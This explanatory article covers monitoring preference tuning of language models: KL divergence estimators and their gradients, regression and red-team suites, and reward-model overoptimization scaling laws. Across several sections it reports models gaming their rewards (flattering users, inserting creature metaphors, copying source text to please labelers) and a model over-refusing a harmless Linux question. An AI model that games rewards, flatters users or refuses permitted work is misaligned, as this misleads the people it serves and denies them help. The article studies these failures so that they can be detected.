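# Monitoring KL Divergence and Running Red-Team Regression Sets During Preference Tuning of Language Models

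## What is preference tuning, and what can go wrong while it runs?

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements about which of several responses is better. It comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text and does little else. Given a prompt asking for the capital of France, for example, it may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Later stages train it to answer. The best-known form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and developers have since used it on Claude, Llama and other leading models.

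Preference tuning changes a model that is already capable, and some of the changes are unwelcome. Developers therefore monitor a run in two ways. They use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. They also rerun a standing set of tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

### A run from start to finish

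OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later runs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the team started with GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, to produce the supervised starting model. One copy of that model then became the policy, which is the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Another copy stayed frozen as the reference policy for measuring drift.

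The team then collected preference data. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine responses from the team's models. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two responses the contractor preferred. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

From these comparisons the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

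P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, so a reward of 2.4 has no meaning by itself.

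The next step was reinforcement learning. The policy sampled a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This step used 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because the reward model scored responses in place of the contractors.

The reward model becomes a worse substitute for human judgment as the run goes on, because it learned mostly from the starting model's responses and the policy gradually stops writing like the starting model. Developers therefore collect comparisons on the current policy's output, retrain the reward model and tune again. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), the earliest work to apply the method to large pretrained language models, describes retraining the reward model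 19 times during a run. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model had seen only the original model's output. Fresh data made no difference on simpler style tasks. Collecting labels during a run was also hard to engineer, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) recommended alternating between large batches of labelling and training. Later recipes have many such rounds; Meta documented five for Llama 2. Each round produces new checkpoints to compare with the old ones.

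### What the run maximizes

The objective of the reinforcement learning step has two terms:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the reference policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and it pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. KL is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The KL coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

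Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, and to preserve some variety in the output. The penalty also helped define their style tasks, since labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution, which actual training only approximates. The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy finds two responses equally likely and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With β at 10, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response about 1.1 times as often as the other. With β at 1 the ratio is 2.7, and with β at 0.2 it is 148, so a one-point error in the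 reward model would almost entirely determine which of the two responses users see.

The same solution is the starting point for direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler route to the same goal. If every reward function implies a best policy, one can run the formula backwards and write the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That extra quantity is hard to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can minimize directly on the preference pairs:

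loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with more force on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. It keeps the reference policy and β, which still governs how strongly the objective resists movement. Since the policy generates nothing while it trains, a developer who wants to know its KL has to draw samples for that purpose.

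### Three ways to fail

Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimization pushes the policy towards responses it overrates as readily as towards good ones. A well-known example is the GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a smaller one, a growing habit in the GPT-5 series of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. The company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, and the reward for that personality favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting. A single such metaphor was harmless, but the repetition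 made the models' writing worse.

A run can also take away an ability or safeguard the model had before. InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text. These losses could have happened even if the reward model scored every response correctly, because the tuning changed parameters that other tasks shared, and the preference data gave those tasks too little weight to protect them.

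A run can break because of a bug in the code or because training becomes unstable. During the GPT-2 work of 2019, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI says this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which presumably cancelled the error in that term, and the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote only those. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished.

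The training reward, which is the average score that the policy's responses receive, is the easiest number to check during a run, but it is a poor way to detect these failures. Under overoptimization, it rises by definition. In the sign-reversal case, the optimizer was working correctly, so a plot of the quantity it was maximizing would have risen as expected. A crash in the reward suggests that something has broken, but a smooth curve rules out few problems.

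The reward can miss lost abilities for a different reason. In InstructGPT, adding pretraining text during tuning restored much of the lost performance but hardly changed how often labelers preferred the model's output, so the people whose choices defined the reward were nearly indifferent to the losses. The reward could also weaken safeguards. When labeling training data, the contractors put helpfulness first, even if a user asked for something potentially harmful, and they put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A policy could therefore have earned more reward by complying with requests when doing so would count against it in the final evaluations.

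Asking the same labelers for a fresh opinion does not fully solve the problem either. The summarization models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The researchers themselves thought the human summaries were better. They suspected that labelers, working quickly, had judged accuracy by whether a summary copied the source.

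### Borrowing the regression test

A regression is a behaviour that is worse in a newer checkpoint or version of a model than in an earlier one. Developers look for regressions by rerunning a collection of tests, called a regression suite, on new checkpoints. Software engineers do the same after every change to a program, rerunning tests that an earlier version passed, because a change that fixes one thing can break another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates regression tests from capability tests, which measure progress on tasks that the system mostly fails. A regression test should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any decline signals a regression. Capability tests can move into the regression suite once the system has mastered them.

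The analogy with software fails in two ways. First, a language model's outputs are random, so the same prompt can produce a good response one time and a bad one the next. A system that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will pass three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time, though nothing about it has changed. Scores on whole test sets also vary, some much more than others. Lambert reports that in the Olmo 3 project, scores from repeated runs of the same models had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

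The other difference is that deciding whether a response passes often takes judgement. A conventional program either returns the right total or doesn't, but a response to a medical question can be accurate and still be evasive and slightly alarming. The grader that decides can be a person, a classifier, a language model or, for some tasks, code. Code is cheap and consistent but rejects valid answers in an unexpected form. Language models can grade free text but need checking against human graders, who are slow and expensive. A grader's definition of success can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

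Safety tests depend on such judgements more than most tests do. Many come from red teaming, in which people or other models try to make a model behave harmfully so that developers can fix the failures. Results are usually reported as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a response the grader considers harmful. A model can bring that rate to zero by refusing everything, so a suite also has to measure over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. Lambert reproduces an exchange typical of 2023 in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the assistant declines to help harm "any other living being".

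### Where practice has moved on

The InstructGPT recipe is still the clearest introduction, but by 2026 it describes only part of how developers train a leading model. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also learn from tasks that a program can check, such as getting a mathematical answer right or writing code that passes its tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and developers use it alongside preference tuning in the same pipeline. The final training stage of DeepSeek's R1, for example, combined checked reasoning problems with reward models trained on preferences.

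For tasks where a program checks the answer, many developers have weakened or dropped the KL penalty, partly because such a program is much harder to overoptimize than a reward model. In *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert notes that GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipe for Kimi K3 has neither a penalty nor a reference policy. When Lambert's group trained TMax, a model that operates a computer through text commands, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group settled on a β of zero.

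Setting β to zero removes the penalty for drift from the objective, but developers can still measure the drift if they keep a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert shows the log of one such run on OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while the KL rises and then fluctuates. Lambert considers this pattern healthy. A very large KL usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

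## What does the KL number measure, and how is it computed?

KL compares how probable the policy's own responses are under the policy and under the reference policy. For a prompt x, the definition is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with each response y sampled from π

If the policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write a given response, the log-ratio for that response is log 2, or 0.693, and if it is half as likely, the log-ratio is −0.693. These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7. Although the log-ratio for a single response can be negative, the average over everything the policy might write is never below zero.

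### From whole responses to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the text so far, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. Averaging both sides gives the chain rule, in which the KL for whole responses is the sum, over positions, of the average KL between the two models' next-token distributions. The averages are over text that the policy wrote, so an early token affects the total both through its own log-ratio and by becoming part of the context for later tokens.

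Small per-token differences add up over a long response. Suppose the log-ratio averages 0.02 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 2% more probable under the policy than under the reference policy. Over 500 tokens the sum is 10 nats, which makes a typical response about 22,000 times as probable.

An exact calculation of the KL divergence would have to cover every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 possible ten-token responses. Developers instead estimate it by sampling responses from the policy, computing the reference policy's probabilities for the same tokens, and averaging the log-ratios.

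### Reverse and forward KL

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Researchers call the quantity defined above the reverse KL. Swapping the models gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages log(π_ref/π) over responses sampled from the reference policy.

Reverse KL is much more sensitive to new behaviour than to lost behaviour. Suppose the reference policy includes a safety warning in 10% of its responses to some prompt, and tuning cuts this to one in a million while nothing else changes. The reverse KL is only 0.11 nats, because the tuned policy almost never samples a response with a warning, while the forward KL is 1.06 nats. If tuning instead raises the rate of responses that insult the user from one in a million to 10%, the reverse KL is 1.06 nats and the forward KL is 0.11 nats.

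Preference tuning uses reverse KL partly for convenience. The policy already generates responses during training, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that forward KL is hard to estimate from those samples. The direction can also affect results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics with each penalty, and reverse KL worked better. They suspect that forward KL kept the model's output more varied than was useful for the task.

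### Three ways to estimate it

Averaging log-ratios is the obvious way to estimate KL from samples, but it is noisy. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared it with two alternatives, and training libraries still use the names from that blog post. Let r be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's probability for it. The estimators are:

- k1 = −log r
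- k2 = (log r)² / 2
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

A vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, is enough to show how they differ. In this example, the policy chooses each token with probability 0.5, while the reference policy chooses A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75.

| Token | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 1 | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

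The true KL is 0.144 nats. Both k1 and k3 have that average, which makes them unbiased, while k2 is about 12% too high.

In a small batch, the average k1 can be negative, although KL divergence never is. For example, if the policy samples one A and three Bs, the average k1 is −0.131, while the average k3 is 0.119. The average k1 is below zero in 31% of four-token batches and in about one in 300 batches of 100 tokens.

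Schulman obtained k3 by adding r − 1 to k1. Over the policy's samples r averages exactly 1, so the added term averages zero and doesn't change the mean. The term also tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels much of the noise. k3 is the vertical gap between the straight line r − 1 and the curve log r. It can't be negative because the line touches the curve at r = 1 and lies above it everywhere else.

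The gain is largest when the two models are close. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single k1 sample was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL would therefore take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. When the true KL was 0.5, the gain was small (2 times against 1.7), and k2's bias rose from 0.2% to 25%.

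Liu and colleagues show that k3 is not always better than k1 and k2, although Schulman concluded that it appeared to be strictly better. Suppose the policy chooses a token once in 10,000 times where the reference policy would choose it 10% of the time. For that token, r is 1,000 and k3 is 992. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 such choices will not contain the token, and their k3 average will be about 0.1 nats too low. If a batch does contain it, the average will be far too high. The same token would add only −6.9 to the k1 sum. If the policy can never produce a token that the reference policy can, r no longer averages 1, and k3 is biased however many samples one takes. This can happen when a sampler discards unlikely tokens and the developer records the probabilities after that cut.

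*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator that is less noisy but uses more memory. It replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token at each position with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. The estimate still depends on which text the policy sampled, but the term at each position no longer depends on which token was drawn there.

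### A good measurement can be a bad training signal

To penalise drift, an optimizer needs the gradient of KL, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise KL fastest. A KL estimator can be correct on average and still produce the wrong gradient.

The policy's parameters affect KL by two routes. They change the log-ratio of any given response, and they change how often the policy writes that response. The full gradient has a term for each:

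∇KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π(y|x) ]

where k is any unbiased estimator. Training code usually captures only one of these terms. InstructGPT and other systems built on PPO subtract β·k1 from the reward and treat the result as a fixed number. The reinforcement learning update then supplies the right-hand term. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, adds β·k3 to the loss and differentiates through it, which supplies the left-hand term.

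For k1, the left-hand term is zero on average. The reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of log π − log π_ref is ∇log π. Its average over the policy's samples is Σ π · (∇π/π) = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π), which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, while putting it in the reward provides the whole gradient.

In the two-token vocabulary, let a single parameter θ set the probability of A to σ(θ), so that θ = 0 gives the 50–50 policy. At that point, raising θ increases log π(A) and decreases log π(B), each at a rate of 0.5, and the true KL rises by 0.275 nats per unit of θ. With k1 in the reward, the average gradient is 0.5 × 0.693 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.405) × (−0.5), which is also 0.275. With k1 in the loss, the average gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

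The same calculation gives 0.250 for k3 in the loss. This is close to the true figure, but it is exactly the gradient of the forward KL, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives for the general case. With k3 in the reward, the gradient is only 0.025, and it can have the wrong sign. Suppose the policy chose A 10% of the time, less than the reference policy's 25%. Then k3 is 0.58 for A and 0.02 for B. The larger penalty discourages A, which the policy already underuses, and so pushes the policy further from the reference. k1 avoids this because it is negative for tokens that the policy underuses, so subtracting it from the reward encourages them.

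### What happens in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested whether these differences matter for real models in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and used a program to check the answers. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss and tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used responses from the current policy. The second column below gives the gradients from the two-token example.

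| Estimator and placement | Gradient (true value 0.275) | Training runs of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.275 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | 0.025 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | 0.250 | Stable |

In theory, putting k1 in the loss should have the same effect as using no penalty. This held in some of the runs, but Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term, though zero on average, still adds enough variance to disrupt training. Liu and colleagues put k1 in the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with β at 0.5, and the run was nearly indistinguishable from one without a penalty. The two findings are compatible because the harm from noise depends on the model and the settings. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level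 Perspective* (2025) reports a worse outcome in diffusion language models, which refine a whole response over several steps. With k1 in the loss, the estimated KL fell sharply below zero and the gradients grew out of control.

Putting k1 in the reward produced better models than putting k3 in the loss, the other stable placement. Shah and colleagues tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were on average a relative 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on science. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. The researchers also measured forward KL and the variety of the models' output, but neither explained the gap.

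They also tested putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss. This supplies both terms of the gradient (0.025 and 0.250 in the two-token example, which add up to 0.275), so in theory even k3 should then work properly. Qwen models trained this way beat the model trained with k3 in the loss alone.

Many large training runs are asynchronous, meaning that some machines keep generating responses with a slightly old copy of the policy while others update it. None of the four placements then gives an unbiased gradient, because the samples don't come from the current policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a lag of 5, 10 and 20 updates, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a lag of 10. Runs with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss were stable, while runs with no penalty, k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward were not. The penalty was therefore useful when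 responses came from an old policy. But in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, with responses from the current policy, the model trained without a penalty did best.

All these experiments used rewards computed by programs, whereas preference tuning relies on a reward model that the policy can exploit. The gradient algebra still applies to preference tuning because it does not involve the reward, but the trained models may rank differently.

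### Combining k3's value with k2's gradient

Although k2 gives the wrong value for the KL divergence, its gradient is useful. Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, which is what k1 contributes when it is in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that using k2 in the loss is equivalent on average to using k1 in the reward when the samples come from the current policy. In their comparison, k2 in the loss kept the 1.5-billion-parameter model closer to the reference policy than k3 did and made the rewards less variable, because k3's pull towards the reference policy levels off. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as probable as the reference policy does, the gradient of k2 has a weight of 6.9, while the gradient of k3 has a weight of only 0.999.

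This suggests a hybrid that reports k3 and trains on k2. In code, it is k2 − stop(k2) + stop(k3), where stop() treats a quantity as a constant. The first two terms cancel, so the expression has the value of k3, but its gradient is k2's because the other terms are constants. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a guide to a training library, lists this as an option. Adding a plus sign to an estimator's name, as in "k3+", makes the code use k2's gradient whatever value it reports.

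The hybrid corrects the gradient at each token but not for the whole response. Liu and colleagues' proof treats a response as a single choice, but training code applies k2 token by token. Yao and colleagues show that a per-token penalty in the loss misses each token's effect on the KL of later tokens. If an unusual first word leads the policy into text that the reference policy would rarely generate, the penalty on the first word should include some of the KL from that later text.

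Shah and colleagues recommend putting k1 in the reward, but this can fail with GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and rescales their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When Yao and colleagues included the KL penalty in the reward before this step, training collapsed for all three of their Qwen3 models. One problem is that if every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties, and the division scales those differences to a standard deviation of 1 however small β is. Shah and colleagues used a method that subtracts a mean but does not divide, so their results do not contradict this. Yao and colleagues instead add the KL of the current and all later tokens after the rescaling. With this change, their largest model solved 96% of MATH500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 90% with the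 usual penalty in the loss. Results on their 4-billion-parameter model were mixed.

Using responses sampled from an earlier copy of the policy introduces a further error unless each response is given an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the earlier copy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's KL penalty omits this weight. Two runs with the same β can therefore penalise drift by different amounts, depending on the estimator, its placement and the age of the samples.

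### Why two reported KLs may not be comparable

A reported KL of 5 means little unless the reader knows how it was computed. The largest discrepancies arise when one report sums KL over the tokens in a response and another averages it. At 0.02 nats per token, the total is 1 nat for a 50-token response and 10 nats for a 500-token response. Tuning often changes response length, so the total can rise while the per-token average stays flat.

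Per-token KL can also be averaged in more than one way. Suppose one response has 10 tokens, another has 990, and each has a total KL of 5 nats. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives 0.25 nats per token, while pooling all 1,000 tokens gives 0.01. GRPO's original objective averages within each response first. The documentation for verl, an open-source training library, describes a variant that divides by a constant to remove the effect of length.

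A mask determines which tokens are included in the KL calculation. Liu and colleagues advise excluding the prompt and the padding that fills short responses to a common length, since the policy did not choose those tokens. Padding left in with a KL of zero lowers the per-token average. Text that a search engine or other tool returns in the middle of a response raises the same issue, because the policy did not choose it either.

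Sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, so changing it can change the KL even when neither model's parameters change. At a temperature of 0.5, the reference policy in the two-token example sharpens from (0.25, 0.75) to (0.1, 0.9), while the policy stays at (0.5, 0.5), and the KL rises from 0.144 to 0.511 nats. If a developer samples at one temperature and computes probabilities at another, the average log-ratio does not estimate the KL at either temperature.

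The reported KL is an average over prompts. A policy may differ greatly from the reference model on requests for medical advice and hardly at all on arithmetic, so changing the proportion of each changes the KL. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires a fixed set of prompts, or at least a fixed mix of prompt types.

Finally, the KL figure depends on the reference policy. Some teams measure from the supervised starting model, and others periodically replace the reference policy with the latest checkpoint. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, if each round reaches its optimum, k rounds with a fresh reference policy each time give the same policy as a single round with β divided by k. For two equally likely responses with scores one point apart, five rounds with β at 1 therefore give the same 148-to-1 odds as one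 round with β at 0.2. The final policy is only 0.005 nats from the newest reference policy but 0.65 nats from the original one. The label "KL" can also be ambiguous, because some newer training methods for models that use tools limit drift from the copy that generated the samples instead of from a reference policy, as Lambert notes.

### Measuring KL under DPO

KL is an average over responses that the current policy would write. DPO computes log-ratios between the policy and the reference policy throughout training, but these don't provide the KL because the responses come from a fixed dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes DPO as a supervised loss. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which computes k3, the result no longer estimates the KL in either direction when it uses tokens that the current policy did not generate.

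In the two-token example, suppose the reference policy generated the dataset, so that A makes up 25% of it and B 75%. The average k1 over the dataset is then −0.131, the negative of the forward KL. The average k3 is 0.119, which matches neither the reverse KL of 0.144 nor the forward KL of 0.131. A real preference dataset may contain responses from several other models or from people, in which case even k1 has no such simple interpretation.

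A developer can get the true figure by sampling responses to a fixed set of prompts at a few checkpoints and computing each response's probability under both the checkpoint and the reference policy.

### The KL of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling improves responses without any training. The reference policy writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The procedure defines a new policy, and researchers often compare trained policies with it at equal KL. The standard formula for its KL from the reference policy is

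log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Because it grows with the logarithm of n, choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives only 5.9 nats.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. A single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n draws can be the best and the other n − 1 must score below it. The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is log n − (n − 1)/n.

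The calculation assumes that the model never writes the same response twice. A real model can, and the true KL is then lower. If the reference policy always gives the same answer, choosing the best of four changes nothing and the KL is zero, not 0.64. If the policy gives two answers equally often, best-of-4 returns the better one unless all four draws are the worse one, so the better answer appears 94% of the time. The KL is then 0.46 nats, and it cannot exceed log 2 (0.69) for any n.

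*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound for every prompt, and so for the average over any mix of prompts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound from the data-processing inequality, which says that discarding information can never increase the KL between two distributions. Each draw has its own rank, even when two draws have the same text. Keeping only the text discards that distinction, which can lower the KL but not raise it. The bound is nearly exact when the model rarely produces the same response twice, as with long, open-ended responses, and loose when a prompt has only a few likely answers.

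## How far can a model move from its starting point before quality falls?

The KL value at which a model starts to get worse depends on the reward model, the training method and the prompts, so developers have to find it by experiment. The most direct way would be to ask people to judge the model at many checkpoints, but measuring small changes in quality takes a great many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a reward model in place of human judges, and much of the later work copies its design.

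### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model labeled the better response in each pair. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The gold model stood in for the human labelers who normally supply the comparisons, except that the researchers could look up the true score of any response.

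As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge" out of 10 responses, but a sentence about a tornado out of 100. The tornado sentence had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt it is erratic, and the gold model also makes mistakes. Out of 30,000 responses to the riddle, the proxy's top choice was a definition of a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

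The team plotted the scores against d = √KL instead of KL. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this is a natural scale. A small change to the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but KL in proportion to the square of that size. Early in a run, the reward should therefore rise linearly with √KL, and in their runs it roughly did.

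### The two curves and their peaks

Two formulas fitted the average gold score R, measured from the starting policy's score:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β describes how much overoptimization lowers it.

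The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |
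| KL at that point, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

Suppose a reinforcement learning run has α = 1 and β = 0.4. The gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL of about 20 nats. By 148 nats, the policy is no better than when it started.

The peak's position is very sensitive to the constants. If β is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the peak moves from 20 nats to 7, and if β is 0.3, it moves to 106. The peak from one project is therefore a poor guide to the peak in another. However, missing the peak by a moderate amount loses little of the possible gain. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a run that stops at half the peak's KL gets 95% of the maximum gain, and one that stops at twice the peak's KL gets 92%, whatever α and β are.

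Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small movements from the starting point.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and so allowed more optimization before the peak. More preference data also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

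The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data. Random error alone can't cause a fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of any rise in the proxy score is real, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls.

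Collecting new comparisons during the run addresses this kind of error. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to a run with k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, by assuming that the constants stay the same and that the distances d add up across rounds. The extra gold score at a given d is β · d · log k. The peak therefore moves k times further out in d, or k² times in KL, so four rounds would raise a limit of 20 nats to 320. The formula must break down when the rounds become very short, and the team did not test the prediction.

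### KL as a gauge and as a brake

The runs above had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score at a given KL did not measurably change. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much like stopping the run early. At the same KL, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, although training may take longer to reach that KL.

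If Gao and colleagues are right, KL can help predict where quality will peak as long as the method stays the same. Their runs with the same proxy and method peaked at similar KLs, so a team that has found the peak once can expect it at a similar KL when it repeats the same setup. KL is not a good way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning peaked at a much higher KL than best-of-n sampling, and the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

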